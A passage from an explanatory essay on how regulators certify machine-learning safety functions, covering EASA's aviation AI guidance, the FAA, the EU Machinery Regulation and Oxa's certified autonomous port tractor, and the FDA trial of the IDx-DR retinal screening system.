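EASA is still preparing the binding rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets the terms for this work, the rules build on Issue 2. EASA told the training magazine publisher Halldale that a second proposal will link these general rules to the existing ones for each part of aviation (Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*). AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) gave 2026 as the planned date for that proposal.

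On 3 June 2026 EASA published a draft of the next concept paper, Proposed Issue 03. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error; symbolic AI, which reasons from stored facts and rules; and systems that operate with a remote user or none at all (EASA, 2026). The consultation closed on 12 August.

### How much authority the system has

EASA sorts systems by how much they decide and do themselves. The sorting also determines how much explanation the user should get.

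| Level | Who decides and acts | Example | Explanation for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | The person, with better information | Display that highlights other aircraft | Nothing beyond the existing rules for displays |
| 1B | The person, with help in choosing | Suggested diversion route | Enough to support the decision |
| 2A | The system, on fixed tasks, while the person oversees it | Preparing the aircraft for landing | Enough to work with the system |
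| 2B | Both, towards a shared goal, with tasks they can reassign | Virtual co-pilot | Enough to discuss and negotiate |
| 3A | The system, while a person can override it | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to override it when necessary |
| 3B | The system alone | Fully autonomous flight | None, because there is no user |

EASA (2026) now also counts a Level 0, for systems that process information in the background without any link to a decision.

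The need for explanation in flight therefore grows with the system's authority until Level 3B, where it disappears. Engineers, certifiers and investigators need explanations at every level, and how much they need depends mainly on the harm a failure could do.

### From requirements to a network on board

EASA calls the evidence that training has worked "learning assurance". It covers all the planned steps used to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The trained model must meet its requirements, perform well on new data and tolerate small disturbances.

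Conventional aviation projects follow a V-shaped process, in which engineers work down from the requirements for the aircraft to the code, then back up through tests of larger and larger parts. Learning adds a second V, making the process W-shaped. The unit being developed is a "constituent", which is one or more learned components plus the ordinary software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs.

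1. **Requirements.** Engineers derive the constituent's task from the system's requirements and safety assessment, and define its operational design domain.
2. **Data.** They collect, label and check data that cover this domain, and split them into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
3. **Training.** They choose and train a model, and estimate how well it will perform on new data.
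4. **Verification of the trained model.** They test it against its requirements, including with slightly altered inputs. This completes the first V.
5. **Conversion.** They turn the model into a version that runs on the aircraft's computer and show that the change has not made it worse.
6. **Verification on board.** They test this version on the aircraft's hardware and then as part of the whole system, where the usual aviation methods apply again.

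The conversion needs its own check because developers train networks on powerful machines and may have to store the weights with fewer digits on the aircraft. Rounding that looks harmless can change an output that was close to a limit.

Developers must archive the data, the tools and each version of the model, so an auditor can trace a network back to the images it was trained on, but still can't trace a requirement to particular weights. A study by EASA and the company Daedalean describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical". *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes this description but attributes the problem to a lack of determinism. The study's description is better, because a network that no longer learns always gives the same output for the same input.

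### How well will it do on new data?

One of the hardest objectives asks for a limit on how much worse the model may perform in service than in development. The simplest such limit comes from a standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality. With confidence 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / (2*n*)),

where *n* is the number of independent test cases. With 40,000 test pictures and 95% confidence, the added term is 0.6 percentage points. But pictures from the same landing approach are nearly copies of one another. If the 40,000 come from only 200 approaches, and the pictures within each approach succeed or fail together, *n* is effectively 200 and the term rises to 8.7 percentage points. The formula also assumes that the test flights resemble later operations.

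EASA therefore also wants tests that cover the operational design domain systematically, including all pairs of its parameters. Suppose a domain has eight parameters, such as visibility and the height of the sun, each divided into five ranges. That gives 390,625 combinations, far too many to fly, but only 700 pairs of ranges, which a few dozen well-chosen test conditions can cover. Such a set would probably miss a fault that occurs only under three particular conditions at once, such as a low sun, a wet runway and worn markings.

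EASA managed MLEAP, a two-year research project to find practical methods for these objectives, which Airbus Protect, the French measurement institute LNE and the software company Numalis carried out (EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*). The project studied performance on new data, robustness, and whether datasets are complete and representative. Most of the uncertainty in the 99.5% recall discussed earlier came from these same questions. Post hoc explanations of individual outputs don't directly resolve any of them.

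### What engineers and investigators should get

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how a system produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. EASA sets nine explainability objectives for everyone except the user during operation.

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-01, EXP-02 | List who needs explanations, and for what purpose |
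| EXP-03 | Choose and document methods that meet those needs |
| EXP-04 | Provide a level of confidence with the output |
| EXP-05 to EXP-07 | Monitor whether inputs, outputs and confidence stay within their limits |
| EXP-08, EXP-09 | Record the monitoring results and the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards |

The explanations should at least clarify how inputs lead to outputs, help find remaining bias, and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour. For image networks, EASA mentions global methods, such as generating the image that most strongly activates part of the network, and local methods, such as heat maps. It gives these only as examples because the research is still developing.

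Only EXP-03 requires a method for explaining the model itself. EXP-04 to EXP-07 describe functions of a runtime monitor, which can work without any insight into the network.

The recording requirements are stricter than those for cars. Recording must start no later than the system does and continue while it operates. Investigators must be able to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and the system's interactions with the crew, which may require pictures of what a person did at the controls. On an aircraft, the memory must survive a crash. The applicant must also supply the tools to read the data.

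In the Tempe investigation, the most useful records were the labels and predicted paths that passed between the stages of Uber's software. EASA does not explicitly ask for such intermediate results. But if investigators have the complete inputs and the exact version of a network that does not learn in operation, they can rerun it and obtain every intermediate value, though they may still not know what those values mean.

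### What the pilot should get

Ten further objectives concern the pilot, air traffic controller or maintenance engineer who uses the system.

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Determine, for each relevant output, what explanation the user needs |
| EXP-11 | Present it clearly and unambiguously |
| EXP-12 | Make it relevant, so that the user can judge whether the decision or action is appropriate |
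| EXP-13, EXP-14 | Match the level of detail to the task and the user, and let users adjust it where the system can be customised |
| EXP-15, EXP-16 | Define when the explanation appears, and give more on request |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that the explanation is valid |
| EXP-18, EXP-19 | Train users to respond to the monitors, and warn them of unsafe conditions in time to act |

A relevant explanation might include the system's goal, the factors it weighed, or the source of its data. For instance, two pilots who rely on weather information from different sources need to know that before they compare conclusions.

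The right time for an explanation depends on what the user can still do. If a system is about to lower the landing gear, the crew should know beforehand, because lowering it changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation, so the crew has to rely on what it learned about the system in training, which EASA calls "latent" explainability. A fuller explanation can follow later.

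More detail improves understanding but takes attention, so a novice on a quiet flight may want a long explanation that would distract an experienced pilot on a difficult approach. EASA also does not assume that explanations increase trust, since an explanation that reveals a malfunction should reduce it.

EXP-17 comes closest to requiring faithfulness. EASA suggests how to demonstrate compliance with most of the other objectives on this list, but not how to demonstrate validity. A developer could satisfy the other objectives with a clear, timely and well-designed explanation that names the wrong cause.

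### A camera that finds the runway

EASA's use cases include a visual landing guidance system that it studied with Daedalean. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of explanation differ.

A camera on a small aircraft photographs the runway ahead. A network marks the corners of the runway in each picture, and ordinary software uses the runway's apparent width to calculate how far away it is. The pilot flies the aircraft and uses the guidance to decide whether to continue the approach, which makes the system Level 1B.

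Suppose the runway is 30 metres wide and each pixel covers 0.0005 radians. From 1,500 metres away, the runway is 30 / 1,500 = 0.02 radians wide, or 40 pixels. If the distance may be wrong by at most 5%, the network's estimate of the width may be off by at most about two pixels. From 3,000 metres, the runway is 20 pixels wide, so a two-pixel mistake causes an error of 10%. The team can require a more accurate network, buy a better camera, or limit the system to the last 1,500 metres. Limiting the system is safety by design and doesn't require an explanation of the network.

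During development, a heat map suggests that the network depends on the white markings at the start of the runway. The engineers remove the markings from their test pictures, and the network can no longer find the runway's corners. It would probably also fail on a runway where snow covers the markings. The engineers add pictures of such runways to the training data, retrain the network and repeat the tests. The certifier sees what was wrong, how the engineers fixed it and how the new version performs.

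The pilot has no use for the heat map. Before the approach, the display should show the expected runway and its width in the database. Suppose the database lists a width of 30 metres, but the runway is 45 metres wide. From 1,500 metres away, the runway appears 60 pixels wide, and the software calculates a distance of 1,000 metres. The pilot can catch this error by checking the displayed width against a chart, but an engineer studying the network would not find it, because the network has marked the corners correctly.

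During the approach, the system can draw the runway's outline over the camera picture so that the pilot can compare it with the view through the windscreen. This serves the purpose of EXP-12, which is to let the user judge the output, though it doesn't explain how the network works. If fog takes the system outside its domain, the system should stop giving guidance and alert the pilot, who can ask for the reason after landing.

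If the company later wants approval for another airport, it has to check the new conditions, add data where necessary and test the model again. EASA also wants the explanation methods reviewed, because the network may rely on different features at the new airport.

### When the black box stays closed

EASA accepts that developers may not be able to make a system's inner workings clear enough to meet every objective. To cover this case, under objective SRM-01 the applicant determines whether gaps in learning assurance and explainability leave too much residual risk, and under SRM-02 the applicant reduces that risk by other means.

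One form of protection is to monitor the output and switch to a conventional backup when something is wrong, as in the Simplex architecture. The landing system, for example, could compare its distance with one from satellite navigation and withdraw the guidance if they disagree. Another is to let the pilot switch the function off. The more critical and autonomous a system is, the more likely it is to need such protection. The applicant cannot use this protection to excuse gaps in the safety assessment, information security or the ethics-based assessment.

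This makes explaining the inside of the network a strong preference. The developer has to try, document the result and add protection for what remains unclear, but EASA does not refuse approval just because nobody can say why a network produced an output. Explanations for users work much more like a requirement. The wording about black boxes also covers gaps in what users receive, but a backup is a poor substitute for that information. A backup can take over from the landing system, but the pilot still has to know that the guidance has gone and what to do next.

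A good explanation cannot replace good test results either. EASA regards learning assurance as a prerequisite, because an explanation has little practical use while nobody trusts the model's performance. *Explainable AI* (2026) similarly proposes certifying systems by performance and explanation together, arguing that performance alone leaves the limits of validity and the reasons for failure unclear. The case of the snow-covered markings in the landing example supports this, although a sufficiently varied test set would have revealed the same weakness.

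### No critical functions and no learning in flight

In aviation, each function has an assurance level based on the worst effect of its failure: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor. EASA will initially accept networks trained on labelled examples only at level C or below. Models trained to find patterns in unlabelled data are limited to level D. Developers also may not give any part of the constituent a lower level than the constituent itself.

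EASA's two reasons are limited operating experience and the lack of accepted methods for some objectives at the highest levels. The zero-failure rule shows how much operating experience would be needed. For large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure may occur at most about once in a billion flight hours, and a major failure at most about once in 100,000. Demonstrating the rate for major failures with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 flight hours without one, or a year for 100 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year. Demonstrating the rate for catastrophic failures would take the same fleet about 10,000 years.

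The proposed rules also prohibit learning during operation in safety-related systems. Developers can still retrain a model on the ground and install it as a controlled update. Without the ban, the network on board would gradually come to differ from the one that was verified, and investigators could no longer reproduce its behavior.

Proposed Issue 03 may loosen one of the limits. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the proposal's opening chapters, a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could have its required assurance level lowered by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This would address a weakness in the present approach, which considers the harm a system could do if it fails but gives no credit for accidents it might prevent. However, approval would then depend on an estimate of prevented accidents, which is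 difficult to verify before the system enters service.

### A standard that leaves out the pilot

Manufacturers need more detailed methods than EASA's objectives provide. Since 2019, a joint committee of the European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart, SAE International, has been writing these methods into a standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. If European and American regulators both accept it, a company could prepare one set of evidence for both.

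Progress on the standard has been slow. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, reports about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a target date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's page, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting material and worked examples to follow in mid-2027.

The draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, up to level C. For air traffic control, it goes one level higher than EASA's concept paper initially allows, so meeting the standard would not guarantee approval in that field. It leaves human factors to a separate report, so it offers little help with what a pilot needs to know. The presentation describes the approach as performance-based and treats safety in machine learning as a matter of performance thresholds and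 acceptable errors. A company could follow such a standard and still have to do most of the work on explanations that EASA requires.

### The American approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024. EASA began with a general framework, whereas the FAA wants to learn from individual projects within its existing rules and write broader guidance later. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and the equipment supplier Collins Aerospace, compare the two agencies' approaches.

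Several of the FAA's seven principles match EASA's limits. The FAA also plans to start with low-risk functions and "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, before it considers "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design and build the system.

Its pilot project is a function from Collins that recommends a cruising altitude. A small network replaces a calculation that takes much more computing power. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is at level D. Collins described the network, its operational design domain, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then agreed on how this evidence could show that the function meets existing requirements.

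Explanations of individual outputs do not appear in that list of evidence. Nor do they appear among the six characteristics of a model that the FAA has discussed with industry:

- precision
- behaviour inside and outside the domain
- expected error
- confidence
- sensitivity to small changes in the input
- completeness of the data

The roadmap does expect people to be able to understand or oversee AI decisions, but oversight can be enough.

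The altitude function is an easy case for this approach. Like the ACAS Xu networks, it imitates an existing calculation, so testers can look up the right answer for any input. A network that finds runways has no such reference, so its developers have more reason to ask what it has learned.

The FAA also objects that the draft standard focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on testing the finished product. The criticism is fair, because a careful process can still produce a poor network. But tests alone would not be enough for the most critical functions.

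### The pilots' case against opaque systems

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots in Europe, and the international pilots' federation IFALPA want a stricter rule than either regulator does. Their December 2025 position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, calls black-box systems unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance if nobody can understand or trace how they reach decisions.

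Engineers can trace conventional aviation software from requirement to code, and the pilots' associations see no reason to accept less from a product because it is labelled "AI". They also argue that a pilot who answers for the outcome of a flight needs enough understanding and control to influence it. They reject campaigns to make people trust AI. In their view, trust should result from transparency, thorough certification and training, and should be no greater than the system deserves.

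They want AI to present options, show how it selected them and how confident it is, and leave the choice to the pilot. They also point out that a system may reach the limits of its domain and stop answering, or give a wrong answer without warning.

EASA replied in comments to Halldale that it limits criticality, bans learning in operation, and expects explanations that help operators understand a system's limits and intervene safely. It shares some of the pilots' concerns, and told aviation authorities in September 2026 that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

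The argument from responsibility is strong, but it mostly supports providing information about outputs and limits. Pilots already fly with software whose code they have never seen, because engineers have checked it and because they learn from displays and training what it will do. For a learned component, working monitors that detect when it leaves its domain would address the complaint about missing warnings, even if the network remains opaque.

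The argument from equal treatment is harder to answer, because learning assurance does not restore the trace from requirement to code. EASA in effect admits this by limiting criticality. But a ban on all opaque components would exclude even a network whose every output engineers can check against a table. And a rule that AI may only offer options would not suit collision avoidance, where a crew has seconds to act and today's systems give it a single instruction.

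The disagreement is likely to grow as EASA moves to its higher levels. ECA warns against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority, and Level 2 already gives it some. At Level 3, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Proposed Issue 03 would let an independent technical system take over the task of oversight from a person. There is some time to settle this. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals for Levels 2 or 3A before 2035, and none for Level 3B until 2050.

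## The EU Machinery Regulation and a certified driverless tractor

AI may take on safety roles in autonomous port machines well before it does in cockpits. In December 2026, news came that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification group, had certified a driverless terminal tractor, a short truck that tows trailers around ports and freight yards. The tractor's AI detects obstacles and avoids collisions.

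TÜV SÜD assessed the tractor under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which on 20 January 2027 replaces a directive from 2006. The regulation covers most machines, from chainsaws to factory robots, and safety components sold separately. It excludes farm tractors, and cars and lorries that need type approval. Makers must first remove the hazards they can, then guard against the others, and finally warn about any risks that remain.

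### Which machines need a notified body

For most machines, makers check the product themselves, sign a declaration that it meets the law and attach the CE mark. A notified body must assess safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It must also assess machines with such systems built in, but "in respect only of those systems".

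A notified body must therefore assess a network that stops the tractor for a person, but not one that only plans the shortest route across a yard. Even when the network needs this assessment, the maker can still assess the chassis without a notified body.

The rules are easier for conventional devices that detect people. A maker that builds a laser scanner to an officially recognised standard covering all the relevant requirements can certify it without an outside body. This gives makers a reason to keep machine learning out of the safety functions, for example by using a conventional monitor to check learned driving software, as in the Simplex architecture.

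The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025) asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after they are sold, or also the far more common networks that stop learning once training ends. The first, narrower reading fits the ordinary meaning better, since a frozen network does not evolve. But the regulation forbids changes to a machine's settings or rules, even in a learning phase, if they could lead to a hazardous situation. Few safety functions that keep learning would meet that requirement, so on the narrower reading the notified-body rule would apply to almost nothing.

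Paul Newman, the founder and chief executive of Oxa, the tractor's maker, takes the broad view. *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety* (Browning, 2026) quotes him as saying that machinery relying on machine learning for safety functions "can no longer be self-declared". Oxa has an interest in that reading, because its competitors would then need the assessment it has already gone through.

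The other duties each cover a different group of machines:

| Duty | Machines it covers |
|---|---|
| Describe the system, its data and its testing in the technical file | Sensor-fed, remotely driven or autonomous machines whose safety-related operations depend on sensor data |
| Give authorities the source code or programming logic on request | All machines with safety-related software, if the authority needs it to check compliance |
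| Keep a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years | All machines whose safety software changes after sale |
| Record safety-related decisions and keep the data for one year | Machines with self-evolving behaviour or logic and varying levels of autonomy, for their software-based safety systems |
| Tell operators what the machine will do and why | Machines with self-evolving behaviour or logic and varying levels of autonomy, "where relevant" |
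| Let a supervisor watch and stop the machine remotely | Autonomous mobile machinery, "where relevant", with or without learning |
| Work in a fenced zone, detect people and obstacles, or both | All autonomous mobile machinery, with or without learning |

### A file about code, for a machine that runs on weights

Every manufacturer has to keep a technical file for at least ten years. It contains the risk assessment, the drawings, the standards applied and the test results. For machines that depend on sensor data, the file also includes, "where appropriate", a description of the "general characteristics, capabilities and limitations of the system" and of the data, development, testing and validation behind it. This requirement resembles EASA's learning assurance in outline but is far less detailed. It does not require the manufacturer to explain individual outputs.

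The clause on source code fits learned components badly. The regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that is "unambiguous and understandable to humans". This definition covers the voter in the BMW example, but not a network's weights. The alternative term, "programming logic", might cover the weights, but the regulation does not define it. An official would learn more from running the network on test data they chose.

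### Recording decisions for a year

Under the Machinery Regulation, makers of autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour must make it possible to record "data on the safety related decision-making process". For a tractor, the data could include which objects the software detected, where it expected them to go and which rule made it brake. In Tempe, investigators had this kind of information only because Uber had chosen to store it. The regulation comes closer to requiring such records than the rules for cars do.

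How close depends on the maker, because the regulation doesn't list the quantities to record. A company that uses a single end-to-end network might log the camera images and the steering commands and argue that no other decision data exist.

The clause also restricts how the data can be used. They serve "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so the clause gives no access to an injured worker or an employer. The data have to be kept for only a year, and a dispute over an injury can easily take longer. The five-year log would still show which software version was installed at the time of the injury.

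### "What it is going to do and why"

The regulation's most explicit demand for explanation is in its section on ergonomics. Where relevant, makers must adapt an autonomous machine with self-evolving behaviour to respond appropriately to people, for instance to their words or gestures. The machine must also tell operators its plans in a way they can understand, for example "what it is going to do and why".

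Suppose a tractor slows down and a display reads "Stopping: person on the left". Ordinary software can produce that message from the detector's output, even if nobody knows how the network recognised the person. If the detector has mistaken a flapping tarpaulin for a person, the message still helps, because a worker can see the error and report it. A system that can't name the detected object would have more trouble giving a reason. The regulation requires the reason to be comprehensible but sets no test of whether it is the actual cause, so a message that gives a plausible but wrong cause could still comply.

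"Operators" are people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. They do not include a docker who walks past the tractor or a visiting driver who gets out of the lorry, although both may be in more danger than operators. The clause is meant to reduce strain on operators, and it does not make their understanding part of the proof that the machine is safe.

The regulation has a separate rule on supervising mobile machines that work without constant human control. The supervisor must get "a complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation and movement in its working area, and an alert when something dangerous or unforeseen requires intervention. The supervisor may only intervene remotely to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must still perform its safety functions by itself, and it must not run while the supervisory function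 is inactive. The rule does not let a maker rely on a remote supervisor to notice hazards, as Uber relied on its test car's operator to notice a pedestrian.

### What TÜV SÜD assessed

Oxa, based in Oxford, develops self-driving software for industrial vehicles. According to Browning, TÜV SÜD's assessment covered the tractor's perception, collision avoidance and cybersecurity. According to Business Quarter's *British autonomous technology secures EU certification* (2026), it covered the safety architecture, including the use of AI in safety functions and the system's protection against corruption.

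The regulation requires protection against corruption for all machines, but this protection matters more for those with learned components. An attacker might make a network miss people by altering some of its weights, without changing any readable code.

TÜV SÜD says the tractor is the first machinery it has certified in which AI performs safety functions. Newman called it "a world-first for Physical AI", a broader claim than TÜV SÜD's, which covers only its own certificates.

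The certificate covers one vehicle configuration, and Oxa takes responsibility as manufacturer for the whole vehicle, not just the software. Oxa also offers its package of sensors, computers and software as a retrofit for existing vehicles. Such a retrofit would probably count as a "substantial modification", so whoever carries it out would become the manufacturer and have to pass their own assessment.

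The first certified tractors are on their way to Dubai, where a joint venture between Oxa and the Dubai Future Foundation will use them in working ports. EU law does not apply there, so for now the certificate is mainly evidence for customers and insurers. Sales under the new European rules can begin on 20 January.

### The missing standards and test results

Neither report names the technical standards that TÜV SÜD used. Normally a maker can follow a harmonised standard, which the EU has officially recognised, and authorities then presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. In May 2026 the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) was still advising makers to assess risks against current technical standards until harmonised standards for the new regulation appeared.

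In July 2025 TÜV SÜD announced that it had assessed a driverless terminal tractor from the Munich company Fernride under the old Machinery Directive. TÜV SÜD examined the hazard analysis, the validation strategy and the safety functions, using ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. Tech.eu's *FERNRIDE becomes first in Europe to earn TÜV SÜD certification* (2025) reports ten safety functions, including one that monitors the hazard zone around the vehicle. EVMagz reports that a tractor from Embotech is also aligned with ISO 13849 and certified only for gated industrial sites.

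ISO 13849 grades controls from a to e according to how often they may fail dangerously. Level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the zero-failure rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take 3 million hours without such a failure, or 342 years for one tractor working around the clock. Makers therefore calculate the rate from the known failure rates of the parts. That method cannot cover a neural network that misses a person while every part is intact, so the assessor needs other evidence.

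The evidence TÜV SÜD accepted on that point is not public. The announcement included no test results, figure for how often the tractor fails to detect people, safety case, or limits on speed and weather. Whether TÜV SÜD examined any model explanation is also not public. Oxa's marketing page, *Putting Physical AI to work*, calls the software "safe, explainable and configurable" but doesn't specify what is explained or to whom. TÜV SÜD could have issued the certificate without looking inside the network, because the regulation requires only the description in the technical file and the messages to operators.

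Some of this silence comes from the law. A notified body's staff must keep what they learn secret, except from the national authorities, and all parties must protect trade secrets unless disclosure is in the public interest. Neither rule stops Oxa from publishing its own results, as Waymo does with its crash record. Oxa's *Industrial Mobile Autonomy is Inevitable* promises "much more to come" on what it means to build a certified safe product of this kind.

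### What the AI Act would have added

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence from 2024, contains three articles that sound more demanding about explanation.

- Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to give its business users instructions that cover accuracy, known limits and circumstances that could create risks. Where applicable, the instructions also describe what the system can do to help explain its outputs.
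- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They have to be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it.
- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when someone uses a high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects them.

Articles 13 and 14 would have applied to the tractor, because the AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it performs a safety function in a product that a notified body must assess under certain EU laws, which used to include the Machinery Regulation. Article 86 covers a separate list of uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, so a worker hit by the tractor could not have used that article to demand an explanation.

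The legislators then changed the timetable. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) cited missing standards and late appointments of assessment bodies, and suggested tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. The final law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets fixed dates instead. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*.

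| High-risk AI | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI built into machinery | 2 August 2027 | No direct application |

The exemption for machinery was added at short notice and remained contentious for a long time, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German organisation for occupational safety in standardisation. The Commission had originally promised only guidelines on how the two laws fit together. It now has to write health and safety requirements for high-risk AI in machinery under the Machinery Regulation. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, EUROGIP expects that manufacturers will in principle avoid a second assessment under the AI Act.

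Avoiding duplicate assessments is sensible, and it weakens human oversight of the tractor little, because the rule on supervisors already covers monitoring and stopping. The loss of Article 13 matters more, because it would have required the provider to tell the port how accurate the detection is and in which conditions it gets worse. Under the Machinery Regulation, the port gets a warning about residual risks, but the fuller description of capabilities and limitations stays in a file for the authorities. The Commission could restore this information in its new requirements. Until it does, a port that wants the accuracy figures has to ask for them in the contract.

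### A port yard and a city street

A yard is easier partly because the tractor needs less distance to stop. Suppose a loaded tractor travels at 20 km/h and can brake at only 3 m/s², half as hard as the car in the earlier braking example. With the same 0.2-second delay, it stops within about 6 metres, while the car needs about 19 metres at a city speed of 50 km/h. The tractor's sensors therefore have to detect people reliably over a much shorter distance.

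A tractor is also usually safe when stopped. A false alarm on a street can cause a rear-end collision, but in a yard it mostly wastes time, so the tractor's developer can set the detector to stop the tractor for anything doubtful.

The Machinery Regulation lets a maker rely on a fence with guards or protective devices around the working zone, whereas a city cannot fence off its pedestrians. A port can also train its workers, make them wear reflective clothing and keep visitors on marked paths, which reduces the variety of people and behaviour the network must handle. These measures again narrow the operational design domain, but here the site's owner can change the surroundings as well as the machine.

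People can still be hurt in the yard. Stacks of containers hide them until the last moment, drivers of visiting lorries may ignore the rules, and a heavy vehicle can kill at walking pace.

The Machinery Regulation is also easier to satisfy than the EU regulation on driverless cars. It sets no target death rate and no speeds at which an autonomous machine must avoid a pedestrian. Its requirements are goals, and if the state of the art does not allow a maker to meet them, the maker must come as close as possible. More therefore depends on the notified body's judgement.

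The notified body also doesn't have to assess the risks at every site because, as Business Quarter notes, the companies that use the tractor remain responsible for doing so at their own workplaces. A port can add a barrier at a blind corner or ban walking at night, which no employer could do on a city street, and it has a legal duty to consider such measures.

Oxa also has commercial reasons for leaving public roads to "later". *Industrial Mobile Autonomy is Inevitable* cites uncertain regulation, enormous costs and long routes to market. One of Oxa's customers nevertheless carried 20,000 public passengers in 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/14* (2025) sets up a separate approval for mobile machinery that travels on public roads, so a certificate for a port yard does not by itself let a tractor cross the street outside the gate to reach a warehouse.

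## Autonomous diagnosis and the medical device regulators

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs without a clinician reading them. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine to receive such an authorisation. The rate at which it misses the disease is public, unlike the rate at which Oxa's tractor fails to detect a person.

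Diabetic retinopathy damages the retina and causes more than 24,000 people in the US to lose vision each year. Treatment works best when doctors find the disease early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. IDx-DR lets primary care practices test for the disease.

### Detectors for known signs of disease

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in which a staff member photographs each retina twice and sends the four pictures to a server. One algorithm checks that the pictures are sharp and well exposed and show the right parts of the eye. If the pictures fail this check, the staff member tries again, and after three failed attempts widens the pupils with eye drops.

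The diagnostic software then uses separate detectors for known signs of the disease, including tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Most are neural networks trained on more than a million small sections of retinal images. Another learned algorithm combines their outputs into a single result, either "more than mild" retinopathy detected or not detected.

Abràmoff and colleagues expect this design to reduce bias, because doctors have known these signs for over a century and the signs are the same in all ethnic groups. They also expect it to be more robust, because the detectors partly overlap, so a small disturbance in a picture is less likely to change the result.

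The separate detectors also help explain errors, much as the stages of Uber's software did. IDx-DR produced more false alarms in people under 65, and the researchers could suggest a cause: younger retinas reflect more light, which the software can mistake for fatty deposits. But most of the detectors are still opaque, and the practice receives only the final result and feedback on picture quality.

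The FDA's limits on use work like an operational design domain. IDx-DR is for adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy, and it works with one camera model. It screens for only one disease. Of the 11 people in the trial with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, it flagged five. The product therefore carries a warning that people with diabetes should be checked separately for glaucoma.

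### 900 patients at ten practices

In the first half of 2017, 900 people with diabetes joined the trial at ten primary care practices. The staff who took the pictures for IDx-DR had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. Certified photographers then used other equipment to take wider, stereoscopic pictures and a scan of each retina, which expert readers graded without knowing IDx-DR's result. IDx, the maker, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor prevented it from accessing the locked software and the results until the trial ended.

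The researchers could compare both results for 819 people.

| IDx-DR's result | Experts found disease | Experts found no disease |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, here 173 of 198, or 87.4%. Specificity is the share of people without it who test negative, here 556 of 621, or 89.5%. The trial recruited extra people with poorly controlled diabetes to get enough cases. The official figures, statistically corrected for this, are 87.2% and 90.7%.

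Both figures exceed the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had discussed with the FDA. But the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could be below the target. The formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 77.5%, which it did. In a worst-case calculation for people without a usable expert grading, sensitivity falls to 80.7%.

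Most of the missed cases were mild. IDx-DR detected everyone at level 43 or above on the experts' severity scale, where "more than mild" disease begins at level 35. In earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly also missed cases, finding 33%, 34% and 73% of them.

### What the FDA relied on

Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's decision summary, which has one sentence on the interpretable design, stating that the system can analyse the disease features that matter to a retina specialist. According to the summary, IDx will make later improvements within a "consistent medically relevant framework". Most of the remaining pages concern accuracy, picture quality, training and software engineering. The FDA concluded that the benefits outweigh the risks because early detection can save sight and high accuracy makes the risk of missed cases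 low.

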